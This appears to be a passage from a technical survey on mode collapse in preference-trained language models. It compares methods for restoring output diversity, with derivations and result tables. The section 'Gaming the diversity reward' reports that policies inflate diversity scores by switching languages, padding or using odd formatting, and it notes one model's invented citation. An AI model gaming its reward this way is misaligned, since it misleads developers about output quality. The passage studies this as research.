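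| b = 0.1, h = 0.2 | 1 | 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 1.0 |
| b = 0, h = 0.1 | 1 | 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 | 0.5 |
| b = 0, h = 0.2 | 0.5 | 33 / 28 / 23 / 16 | 0.5 |

Flattening the reference policy has the same effect as lowering b. If the penalty uses πref^s instead of πref, the cross-entropy weight becomes sβ and the entropy weight stays at β, so setting s = 1 − α/β removes the double counting. The developer only has to multiply log πref by s, because the normalizing constant is the same for every response to a prompt. Raising the reference model's temperature token by token would not have the same effect.

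### Soft preference learning

Slocum and colleagues call the version with separate weights soft preference learning and train it with a small change to the DPO loss:

−log σ( h log[π(y₁|x)/π(y₂|x)] − b log[πref(y₁|x)/πref(y₂|x)] )

When h equals b, this is ordinary DPO. Otherwise, h/b acts as a temperature on whole responses. Setting the ratio to the sharpening exponent γ exactly undoes the double counting. By the HelpSteer estimate, γ is only 1.03 for 200-token responses at a β of 0.1. Slocum and colleagues fixed b at 0.1 and tried ratios from 1.1 to 11, so their gains probably come mostly from flattening the policy in general rather than from cancelling a typicality bias.

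One experiment compared soft preference learning with DPO at higher sampling temperatures, using Mistral-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on human comparisons of chatbot answers. It used three measures of quality and three of diversity. Soft preference learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than plain temperature scaling in all nine pairings of these measures. In six of the nine, it also beat methods that raise the temperature but exclude unlikely tokens.

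When asked for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a relative, a model trained with ordinary DPO kept naming the doctor Amelia. At a temperature of 1.4, its stories varied more but began to break down into fragments of code and random words. Soft preference learning with a ratio of 2 produced varied and mostly readable stories. However, one of its answers about social class, though readable, cites a page number for a Frantz Fanon quotation that appears to be invented.

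Slocum and colleagues also tested whether variety helps with mathematics. They trained a different Mistral model on UltraFeedback and sampled 128 solutions to each problem. The table gives the percentage of hard problems solved on a grade-school test (GSM8K) and a harder test (MATH).

| Training and sampling | GSM8K, 1 attempt | GSM8K, 128 attempts | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
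| DPO | 1.4 | 48.8 | 0.9 | 28.0 |
| DPO, temperature 1.1 | 1.2 | 54.1 | 0.9 | 30.6 |
| DPO, temperature 1.2 | 0.6 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 21.3 |
| Soft preference learning, ratio 1.1 | 1.2 | 58.3 | 0.8 | 29.2 |
| Soft preference learning, ratio 1.2 | 0.9 | 43.1 | 0.9 | 31.9 |

Soft preference learning gave the best result on each test, but at different ratios. A ratio of 1.2 was best on MATH but worse than ordinary DPO on GSM8K, so a developer would need to tune the ratio for each task. On problems of medium difficulty, ordinary DPO did best at every number of attempts. When the researchers added a sampling rule that drops very unlikely tokens, DPO was best on the hard GSM8K problems and soft preference learning was best on the hard MATH problems. The evidence supports a modest benefit for hard problems with many attempts, and worse performance elsewhere.

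Higher ratios also made the model's confidence in multiple-choice answers match its accuracy more closely. DPO had made this match worse on both tests than it was before preference training. Ratios slightly above 1 also improved accuracy on both tests.

In theory, setting h to 1 makes the policy reproduce the raters' split of opinion, weighted by the reference policy, but quality fell at values that high. Slocum and colleagues suspect that noisy labels caused the drop, because raters disagreed in 37 percent of comparisons in the chat data.

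### Matching preferences without a reference policy

To match raters' preferences, Xiao and colleagues drop the reference policy. Their target policy is proportional to exp(r(x,y)), and they work out which regularizer R(π) makes that policy optimal.

Maximizing Σᵢ πᵢ(rᵢ + R(πᵢ)) over probabilities that sum to one requires

rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢR′(πᵢ) = constant

In the target policy, rᵢ equals log πᵢ plus a constant. The derivative of πR(π) must therefore be −log π plus a constant, and integrating gives

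R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π

Neither constant affects the optimum. For example, the average of C₂/π is C₂ times the number of possible responses, whatever the policy. The remaining term is −log π, whose average is the entropy, so preference matching is the case where h is 1 and b is 0. In that case, a lopsided reference policy can no longer distort the raters' split of opinion.

A typicality bias in the reward would remain, but it would have little effect between responses with equal true reward. The optimum would be πref^α · exp(rtrue), and with α at 0.1 the four jokes would have shares of 26, 26, 25 and 23 percent. An unusual joke would need a lead in true reward of only αD, because the penalty would no longer add βD.

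But the model may then write nonsense, which was also a risk with Çağatan and Akgün's entropy bonus. A model with OPT's vocabulary of 50,272 tokens can write about 10^235 strings of 50 tokens. If one in 10^100 were sensible, each sensible string would need a reward about 230 higher than the others for the sensible strings to get half of the total probability. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B this way, its text had a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under the ordinary KL penalty. The increase was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, from 5.5 to 7.2.

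Xiao and colleagues therefore use a conditional version, which applies −log π only where πref is above a cutoff and the ordinary KL penalty elsewhere. To test it, they sample two responses and measure how far the policy's relative probabilities for them diverge from the reward model's predicted preference. They report that this divergence fell by 29 percent for Llama-2-7B and 41 percent for OPT-1.3B. The Llama figure comes from runs with a β of 1, where the divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57. At a β of 0.1, it fell from 1.53 to 1.33 at best, or about 13 percent.

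The cutoffs were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. A response of a hundred tokens almost never has a probability that high, so the rule presumably applied to individual tokens. But the theorem is about whole responses and doesn't guarantee matching under a token-level rule.

Some of the improvement in matching may also be an effect of length. In the Llama runs with a β of 1, responses averaged 108 tokens under the KL penalty and 254 under the conditional method with a cutoff of 0.3. An entropy bonus can lengthen responses, because every extra token with some uncertainty adds to the bonus. The longest averages were 256 tokens, which looks like the maximum length. If nearly all responses reach the maximum, two responses to a prompt no longer differ much in length, which alone makes their probabilities less lopsided.

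Reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 in the same comparison, even though the method rewards entropy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the policy focused on text above the cutoff. If the figures are per-token averages, as their size suggests, longer responses could also explain the drop, and total entropy would have risen from about 113 to 201 nats per response.

### Do other divergences help?

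In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual reverse KL penalty causes much of the loss of variety when models are trained on verifiable rewards. They found that models trained with this penalty, or with none, could solve only about 85 percent of the problems they had solved before. They propose using mass-covering divergences, such as forward KL, instead.

Before training, they sample several answers to each question from the reference policy and separate the questions it nearly always gets right from the rest. On the harder questions, the model trains on the reward with no penalty. On the easy ones, it trains on the divergence with no reward. For the forward KL divergence, that part of the loss is

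E[log πref(y|x) − log π(y|x)], averaged over responses y from πref

Only the second term depends on the policy, so minimizing the loss is the same as fine-tuning the model on the reference policy's own answers. The researchers keep an easy question only if one more sampled answer is correct, so the model is in effect fine-tuned on correct answers to questions it could already solve.

Li and colleagues report that this method improved both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k over GRPO in mathematics and in writing database queries, with Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. It also prevented most of the forgetting on other kinds of task. But the method changes the direction of the divergence, the questions it applies to and the text the model trains on. To isolate the effect of the direction, researchers would need to apply both divergences to the same questions with everything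 else fixed.

Xiao and colleagues derive a general form of the optimal policy for any penalty in the f-divergence family:

π⋆(y) = πref(y) · g((r(y) − λ)/β)

where λ makes the probabilities sum to one and the function g depends on the divergence. Responses with equal rewards therefore keep their reference proportions under all these penalties, not only the two KL versions. Xiao and colleagues add that the reverse KL penalty is the only one that can match raters' preferences when the reference policy is uniform. By their standard, the alternatives are slightly worse.

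This argument and the similar one by GX-Chen and colleagues concern the optimum. Li and colleagues measured models after limited training, when the direction of the KL divergence can matter, as it did in Dymetman's toy models. Li and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with the theory, but their explanation conflicts with it. They write that reverse KL in theory forces the policy onto a single high-probability solution, and GX-Chen and colleagues showed that this textbook claim doesn't hold for flexible policies.

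When the reward has a typicality bias, the forward penalty also leaves more probability on the rarer jokes than the ordinary penalty does. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.01, the ordinary penalty leaves the four jokes at 96, 4, 0 and 0 percent. Solving the forward-penalty formula for the same biased reward gives about 88, 9, 3 and 1 percent, which is still far from the original 40, 30, 20 and 10.

The forward KL penalty can also make the policy less conservative. Suppose πref gives a familiar answer 99.3 percent of the time and a better one 0.7 percent, a log-probability difference of about 5 nats. With β at 0.1 and an unbiased reward, the better answer must score 0.5 higher to become equally likely under the ordinary penalty, but only about 0.2 higher under the forward one. A typicality weight of 0.1 in the reward raises the required lead by another 0.5 under either penalty.

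### Scaling rewards by rarity

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* rescales the reward, whereas the methods so far change the penalty. Its method, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, r(o)/p(o). This cancels the advantage that ordinary updates give to common outcomes.

Taken literally, the average of r/p under the policy is the sum of all the rewards, which no policy can change. The method works because it treats p as a fixed number when computing the gradient. For a policy with one adjustable logit zᵢ per outcome, the result is

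dzᵢ/dt = rᵢ − pᵢ Σₖ rₖ

The update stops when each outcome's probability equals its share of the total reward. The update is also the gradient for minimizing the mass-covering forward KL divergence from this target distribution to the policy.

The target doesn't contain πref, so equally good outcomes are equally likely. Even with a typicality weight of 0.1 and a true reward of 1, the four jokes would have shares of about 27, 26, 25 and 23 percent. Adding a KL penalty pulls the result back toward the reference policy and restores some of that policy's conservatism.

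In a grid world with several equally rewarding regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the scaled version found all of them. The error relative to the target fell from 0.028 to 0.003 in two dimensions, but only from 0.00052 to 0.00037 in four. The paper also reports less collapse in tests with language models and molecule generation, with performance that matched or exceeded the baselines.

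Learned reward models pose two difficulties for this method. First, their zero point is arbitrary. If a good answer scores 3 and a poor one scores 1, the good answer gets 75 percent of the probability. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the preference unchanged but lowers the good answer's share to 54 percent. Second, many poor outcomes can together take most of the probability. If one outcome scores 1 and a thousand others score 0.01 each, the best outcome gets only 9 percent.

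The other difficulty is estimating an outcome's probability. The algorithm counts how often each outcome appears in a group of samples, which is easy when outcomes are final answers or grid positions. But if a model writes 16 different stories, each has a frequency of 1/16 and every reward grows by the same factor. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so this increase would have no effect. A developer would first have to decide which stories count as the same outcome, such as those that share a plot.

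### Rewarding responses for being different

Several methods build diversity into the training signal. Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) applies DPO to pairs in which the preferred response is good and rare and the rejected one is poor and common. DARLING uses reinforcement learning with a reward that multiplies quality by a learned measure of diversity.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces a third method, MoDA. During training, the system prompt gives the model one of six numbered roles, with no description of what the role means. The six responses to a prompt then earn rewards for being good and for differing from one another:

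reward = quality + w · gate · (distance to the nearest other response) + penalties

Here w is a weight, and the distance is computed from embeddings of the responses. Using the distance to the nearest response instead of the average distance prevents five similar answers from getting credit just because the sixth is an outlier. The gate is 1 if the response passes a quality threshold and 0 otherwise. MoDA sets the threshold separately for each prompt, using the scores of five responses from the original model. This avoids comparing rewards across prompts. At inference, a user can leave out the role to get a normal answer or run all six roles to get a varied set.

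The table compares the methods on Qwen3-8B with step-by-step reasoning turned off. The diversity scores are for open-ended requests.

| Training | Average distance in meaning | Effective number of answers | Accuracy on seven general tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 1.8 | 62.9 |
| DARLING, MoDA's training prompts | 0.20 | 2.3 | 57.9 |
| DARLING, original recipe | 0.19 | 2.2 | 62.7 |
| DivPO | 0.27 | 2.9 | 66.2 |
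| MoDA | 0.48 | 4.4 | 73.2 |

*Forty Shades of Blue* concludes that MoDA beats every baseline on both diversity and quality. But it measures accuracy on normal answers without a role and diversity on answers with roles, so the scores don't show that the varied answers were good. More than 80 percent of the accuracy gain came from two of the seven tests, TruthfulQA and HellaSwag. With reasoning turned on, average accuracy rose by only one point.

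Direct ratings of the varied answers were mixed. With reasoning off, quality rose from 4.58 to 5.47 on NoveltyBench, a test of creative variety, but fell from 4.03 to 3.80 on a test of generating hypotheses. With reasoning on, diversity was much higher, but NoveltyBench quality fell from 4.90 to 3.39.

The measured gain in diversity also depends on the measure. MoDA's training rewards distance between embeddings, and the average distance in meaning more than tripled. The score from a separate classifier that judges whether two responses differ rose only from 0.40 to 0.47. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a policy can more easily raise a score that resembles its training reward.

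One example shows MoDA's benefit and its limits. When asked for a well-received book that often appears on lists of top books, the original model gave *To Kill a Mockingbird* six times out of six. MoDA's six roles gave six different books, but three had similar titles (*The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus* and *The Night Tiger*), a fourth was *The Midnight Library*, and some of the six don't often appear on such lists.

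### Gaming the diversity reward

Policies can score higher on diversity measures without offering users better choices. Switching languages, padding and odd formatting can all make similar answers look different. MoDA subtracts reward for excess length, answering in the wrong language and mentioning the role. *Forty Shades of Blue* reports that quality sometimes dropped without the language penalty because the model began mixing languages.

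The penalties didn't prevent every quality problem. A GLM-4-9B model trained with MoDA opened its answers with pointless phrases such as "As a model…", which the reward model failed to discourage. Removing these openings raised its NoveltyBench quality from 2.74 to 3.30, still below the original model's 4.14. When Qwen models without reasoning were tested on proposing future research papers, the one trained with DARLING on MoDA's prompts had by far the highest diversity, but its quality fell from 4.25 before training to 2.33.

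Tests of MoDA's components support the gate. A version trained only for diversity scored highest on variety, but its accuracy collapsed when it used roles. A version trained on a weighted sum of quality and diversity gained little variety when the diversity weight was small and lost accuracy with roles when the weight was larger. A version trained only for quality produced less varied output than the original model did when given the role prompts.

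A diversity bonus can offset a typicality bias without measuring it. Suppose α and β are both 0.1, and a joke earns an extra 0.5 whenever another sampled joke differs from it. The expected bonus for joke i is 0.5(1 − pᵢ), so common jokes earn less. Training then settles where

β log pᵢ + 0.5pᵢ = (α + β) log πref(i) + constant

The solution gives the four jokes shares of about 38, 31, 22 and 10 percent, close to the original mix, instead of 53, 30, 13 and 3. But two jokes with equal probabilities get equal bonuses, which cancel, so an unusual joke still needs the same lead in quality to become as common as a typical one. DivPO can reduce the lead it needs, because it rewards rarity directly. If the reference policy supplied the samples, DivPO's pairs favor less typical text, the opposite of a typicality bias.

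These experiments show whether a method increases variety, but not whether it removes double counting, because none of them measured α. The last table gives the effects the formulas predict if the reward has a typicality bias. "Conservatism" means how much better in true quality an unusual response must be to become as likely as a typical one, and "ties" means the balance among equally good responses.

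| Change to training | Conservatism | Ties | Acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller β, for comparison | Lower | Less even | Conservatism, at the expense of ties |
| More weight on entropy | Unchanged | More even | Ties |
| Less weight on cross-entropy, or a flatter reference policy | Lower | More even | Both |
| Preference matching | Only the reward's bias remains | Nearly even if α is small | Both, but needs a safeguard against nonsense |
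| Forward KL penalty | Lower in the two-answer example | More even when β is small | Both, in part |
| Inverse probability scaling | Only the reward's bias remains | Nearly even if α is small | Both, for outcomes that can be counted |
| DivPO | Lower | More even | Both |
| Bonus for differing from other samples | Unchanged if the bonus depends only on frequency | More even | Ties |

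## Can variety be recovered without retraining?

People who use a finished model can change the prompt or the sampling temperature, but not the reward, KL penalty or training data. If they have the weights, they can also combine the model with its base model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues' paper proposes typicality bias as a cause of mode collapse and offers a prompt, called Verbalized Sampling, to work around it.

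### Asking for a distribution

Verbalized Sampling replaces a request for one joke about coffee with a request for five jokes and the probability of each. A program then picks one at random according to the stated probabilities. In the paper's example, the probabilities are 0.18, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10 and 0.07. They add up to 0.62, so dividing each by the total gives the jokes chances of 29, 24, 19, 16 and 11 percent.

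The argument for the method starts from a fully collapsed model, which always gives its most likely output. When asked for one joke, the model gives the most typical joke, but when asked for a list, it gives the most typical list, which still contains several jokes. Picking from that list at random makes each joke equally likely. If the list also includes accurate probabilities, weighting the picks by them can reproduce the reference policy's proportions.

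The table uses the same four equally funny jokes, with reference shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and a sharpening exponent of 2. It shows how often each joke appears if the model gives the same list every time.

| Request | Share of each joke (%) |
|---|---|
| One joke | 53 / 30 / 13 / 3 |
| All four jokes | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 |
| All four, with accurate probabilities | 40 / 30 / 20 / 10 |
| The two most common, with accurate probabilities | 57 / 43 / 0 / 0 |

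The last row is more repetitive than asking for one joke. A short list helps only if the model has collapsed severely or if its lists vary from call to call.

### Results on creative writing

Zhang, Yu and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They collected 30 responses to each of 100 prompts for poems, stories and jokes. The list methods produced five responses per call. They calculated the diversity score as 100 × (1 − the average similarity between the responses' embeddings). People also rated pairs of responses from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

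| Task | Diversity score: one at a time / plain list / Verbalized Sampling | Human rating: one at a time / plain list / Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 / 18.3 / 21.9 | 1.90 / 2.07 / 2.39 |
| Stories | 22.2 / 29.6 / 34.7 | 2.74 / 2.76 / 3.06 |
| Jokes | 30.0 / 58.8 / 62.5 | 1.83 / 2.93 / 3.01 |

Verbalized Sampling's diversity scores are 1.6 to 2.1 times those of direct prompting, but asking for a plain list without probabilities provides 59 to 89 percent of the gain. The human ratings are better evidence for adding probabilities, at least for poems and stories, but they cover only 30 pairs per method and task, from one model for each task.

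The paper's introduction reports that human evaluation scores rose by 25.7 percent. That matches the increase for poems, from 1.90 to 2.39. The evaluators were scoring how different the poems seemed, not how good they were.

In one example, a model prompted directly for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" wrote three versions in which a woman called Elara vanishes from her side of the bed. With Verbalized Sampling, it wrote stories about an email from a friend, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing at work.

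The creative-writing scores count every response in a list, so the stated probabilities affect them only by changing what the model writes. A test that simulated conversations about donating to charity used the probabilities to choose responses. The statistic for the gap between simulated and human donations, which is 0 for a perfect match, was 0.39 with direct prompting, 0.25 when a program picked from the list by stated probability, and 0.20 when it picked at random. The random version also let the model choose the length of the list, which may have affected the result, but these scores give no sign that the probabilities themselves helped.

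Zhang, Yu and colleagues also tested Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model, at different stages of training. The base model's poems had a diversity score of 45.4. After DPO, the score was 10.8 with direct prompting and about 30 with Verbalized Sampling, or 23.8 and 66.8 percent of the base model's score. Verbalized Sampling therefore recovered a little over half of the diversity lost in training.

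### What the proof requires

The proof that Verbalized Sampling can reproduce the reference distribution is a construction. If the list contains responses yᵢ with stated probabilities pᵢ, picking by those probabilities gives

P(yᵢ) = pᵢ

Setting pᵢ equal to πref(yᵢ|x) for every possible response then reproduces πref exactly, so a list can encode the distribution. But that is no reason to expect a model's most likely list to contain those numbers, and the paper acknowledges that the construction assumes the model is accurate enough.

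The list must also include every possible response, which is feasible for US states but impossible for stories. If five stories together have a probability of one in a million under πref, no choice of five numbers can bring the result close to πref.

The US states test is therefore the most favorable case. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for all possible answers to "Name a US state" with their probabilities, averaged the probabilities over ten trials, and compared them with how often each name appears in RedPajama, a large collection of web pages. The KL divergence was 0.12 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.13 for GPT-4.1. Direct prompting gave 16.1 and 14.9, because the models kept naming the same few states. But assigning all 50 states equal probability gives 0.44, so most of the improvement comes from naming every state.

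The match with RedPajama also doesn't show that the models recovered what a base model would answer, since they may just know which states people write about most. Washington ranks third in the web counts, presumably because those counts include mentions of the capital and the president. On 40 other questions with many valid answers, the researchers counted how often each answer appeared instead of using stated probabilities. Verbalized Sampling had an average divergence of 3.50 from web frequencies, compared with 4.27 for a plain list and 14.43 for direct prompting.

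The probabilities that models state are often inaccurate in other settings. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models usually stated their confidence in their answers as a multiple of 5 between 80 and 100 percent.

### Hidden variety

A prompt can't change a model's weights, so any variety it brings out was still there after training. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78 percent of calls. When they told it to answer A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, it answered A in all 200 calls.

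They measured errors by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move for two distributions to match. Across five such tasks, eight prompts that asked for one answer per call had average errors of 0.43 to 0.52. Asking for a list of examples reduced the error to 0.03, as did asking for stated probabilities. The low error is weak evidence of knowledge when the prompt gives the target, because the model only has to repeat it.

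The survey experiment is more informative because its prompt didn't contain the answer. On 100 opinion questions, asking GPT-4o to play 100 different people gave an error of 0.46 relative to real survey results, while asking once for the distribution of opinion gave an error of 0.22. The model described the range of opinion more accurately than its individual answers reflected it, but this doesn't show that it could write a thousand different stories.

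Recovering variety through prompting doesn't show what suppressed it. Jang and colleagues found the same kind of collapse in a Mistral model whose developers describe supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF. Asking for a list should help no matter whether the collapse comes from a typicality bias, uniform training examples or the optimizer, so the success of Verbalized Sampling is little evidence for double counting.

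### Tests on newer models

Later comparisons support asking for several responses at once, but adding probabilities often didn't help. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured the share of valid answers that models gave to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, adding probabilities to a request for all answers raised coverage from 92.4 to 93.8 percent for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but lowered it from 92.8 to 87.2 percent for GPT-4o. The original Verbalized Sampling prompt reached only 89.3 percent for the Llama model and 77.6 percent for GPT-4o.

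Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, compared methods on newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with up to 512 responses per prompt. To keep bad answers from counting as variety, they measured diversity only among responses that scored above 95 percent of the average quality under direct prompting. Asking for a plain list of responses often beat every earlier method they tried, including Verbalized Sampling. They suggest that their results differ from the original ones because they tuned the number of responses per list and collected many more responses.

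They also found that diversity under earlier methods stagnated or fell as models became more capable. Zhang, Yu and colleagues had reported that larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity from Verbalized Sampling as smaller ones. These findings are compatible because the gain over direct prompting can grow while direct prompting gets more repetitive. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) used a multi-turn version of Verbalized Sampling to generate test scenarios and also found the largest gains in the most capable models. However, it compared this version with a single request, not a plain list.

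In the original experiments, plain lists and standard Verbalized Sampling both tended to lower judged quality, though less in larger models, and quality fell as lists got longer. The largest drop for jokes was in Llama 3.1 70B, from 84.3 with direct prompting to 76.4 with Verbalized Sampling, but a plain list also lowered the score, to 78.1. Both methods add little computation for someone who wants five ideas, but someone who wants one story has to generate five and discard four.

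*Gacha Decoding* uses an external random number generator to make the random choices instead of the model. The model lists options for one decision, such as a story's setting, and the generator picks one. The model then lists options for the next decision given that choice, and writes the response after all the decisions are made. On open-ended chat with Opus 4.8, about 12 responses produced this way covered as much variety as 256 from Verbalized Sampling. Counting responses understates the compute required, since each response needs several rounds of listing first. The method picks uniformly among the options, so it is not designed to restore the reference policy's proportions.

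In *Creative Priming*, Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to write short guidance for each prompt and left the answering model unchanged. They trained the guidance model on the answers of Qwen3-8B, but its guidance also led four commercial models to produce 4.5 to 10 times as many distinct responses, with slightly higher quality. This approach requires training, but not access to the answering model's weights.

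### Raising the temperature

In theory, a higher temperature can undo sharpening exactly. Sampling whole responses at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and renormalizes. If T equals the sharpening exponent γ, the optimal policy πref^γ · exp(rtrue/β) becomes

πref · exp(rtrue/(γβ)) = πref · exp(rtrue/(α+β))

For the four jokes, sampling at a temperature of 2 changes the probabilities from 53, 30, 13 and 3 percent back to 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. Training with a higher entropy weight of α + β would have produced the same policy, so an unusual response still needs the same lead in quality to become as likely as a typical one.

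In practice, samplers apply temperature one token at a time, which doesn't exactly reverse the sharpening of whole responses. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes the difference to the fact that token-level sampling renormalizes at every step, by an amount that depends on the text so far, while applying temperature to whole responses renormalizes once.

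In the earlier story example, an exponent of 2 made the opening with 10 possible endings 100 times as likely as the one with 1,000. Applying a temperature of 2 to whole responses would make the two openings equally likely again. Applying it token by token only takes the square root of the odds at the first choice, so the opening with 10 endings is still 10 times as likely as the other and begins 91 percent of stories.

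Raising the token-level temperature can also damage coherence. Suppose that at every step ten sensible tokens share 99.9 percent of the probability and 50,000 unsuitable ones share the rest. At a temperature of 1, a 200-token response has an 18 percent chance of containing an unsuitable token. At 1.2, the unsuitable tokens' share rises from 0.1 to 1.3 percent, and the chance rises to 93 percent. At 2, most tokens would be unsuitable. Excluding very unlikely tokens reduces this damage.

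For a severely collapsed model, even the maximum temperature may be too low. In one of Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's log-probabilities for the top two answers differed by 14 nats. Restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of 14/log(7/3), or about 17, and the API allows at most 2. At a temperature of 2, the second answer would appear only about once in 1,100 calls. *Gacha Decoding* notes that users can't change the temperature of the newer closed models it tested when reasoning is on.

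Temperature and Verbalized Sampling can work together. In tests on poems with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperatures from 0.4 to 1.4, Verbalized Sampling gave a better trade-off between diversity and quality than direct prompting or asking for a plain list.

### Bringing back the base model

Another approach is to mix the trained model with an earlier version of itself. If a sampler could average the log-probabilities of whole responses, with weight w on the trained policy and 1 − w on πref, the result would be

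π⋆^w · πref^(1−w) ∝ πref^(1+wα/β) · exp(w·rtrue/β)

Mixing gives the optimal policy for a KL penalty of β/w, so an equal mix has the same effect as doubling β. With α and β at 0.1, the probabilities of the four jokes move from 53, 30, 13 and 3 percent to about 47, 31, 17 and 6 percent. But an unusual response that is 5 nats less likely under the reference model now needs a true reward 1.5 higher than a typical response's, instead of 1.0 higher, to be sampled as often.

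*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BACo, which uses a router to choose whether the base model or the trained model supplies each token, instead of averaging the two. One version takes the base model's token when that model gives no single token a high probability, but uses the trained model for function words such as "and" or "if".

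On its own, Llama-3-8B gave an average of 8.1 distinct answers in ten responses to the same prompt, with a reward of 1.3, while its instruction-tuned version gave 2.6 with a reward of 7.6. Across three kinds of open-ended task, the best router improved a joint measure of diversity and quality by 21.3 percent over the strongest alternative. The alternatives included higher temperatures and averaging the two models' predictions, but not Verbalized Sampling.

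Independent figures in *CreativeInstruct* (2026) are less consistent. With BACo, the effective number of different responses, measured by wording, rose from 4.9 to 6.2 on Llama-3.1 8B but only from 4.9 to 5.4 on Qwen2.5 7B. On the Llama model, a separate measure of overlap between responses worsened from 0.17 to 0.22.

BACo has to run two models, and it needs a base model, which developers of closed systems rarely release. Mixing the two models' weights leaves only one model to run. Jang and colleagues added a fraction of the change that instruction tuning had made to a base model's weights. For Qwen2.5, the average sampling error rose from 0.20 with none of the change to 0.46 with all of it. They didn't test how useful the intermediate models remained.

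*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) restores only some of the pretrained layers. On questions with many valid answers, this method produced the most diverse answers in three model families, and most of them stayed correct. Its answers were still the most diverse when every method used a Verbalized Sampling prompt, so the prompt alone had not brought out all the variety the pretrained layers could supply.
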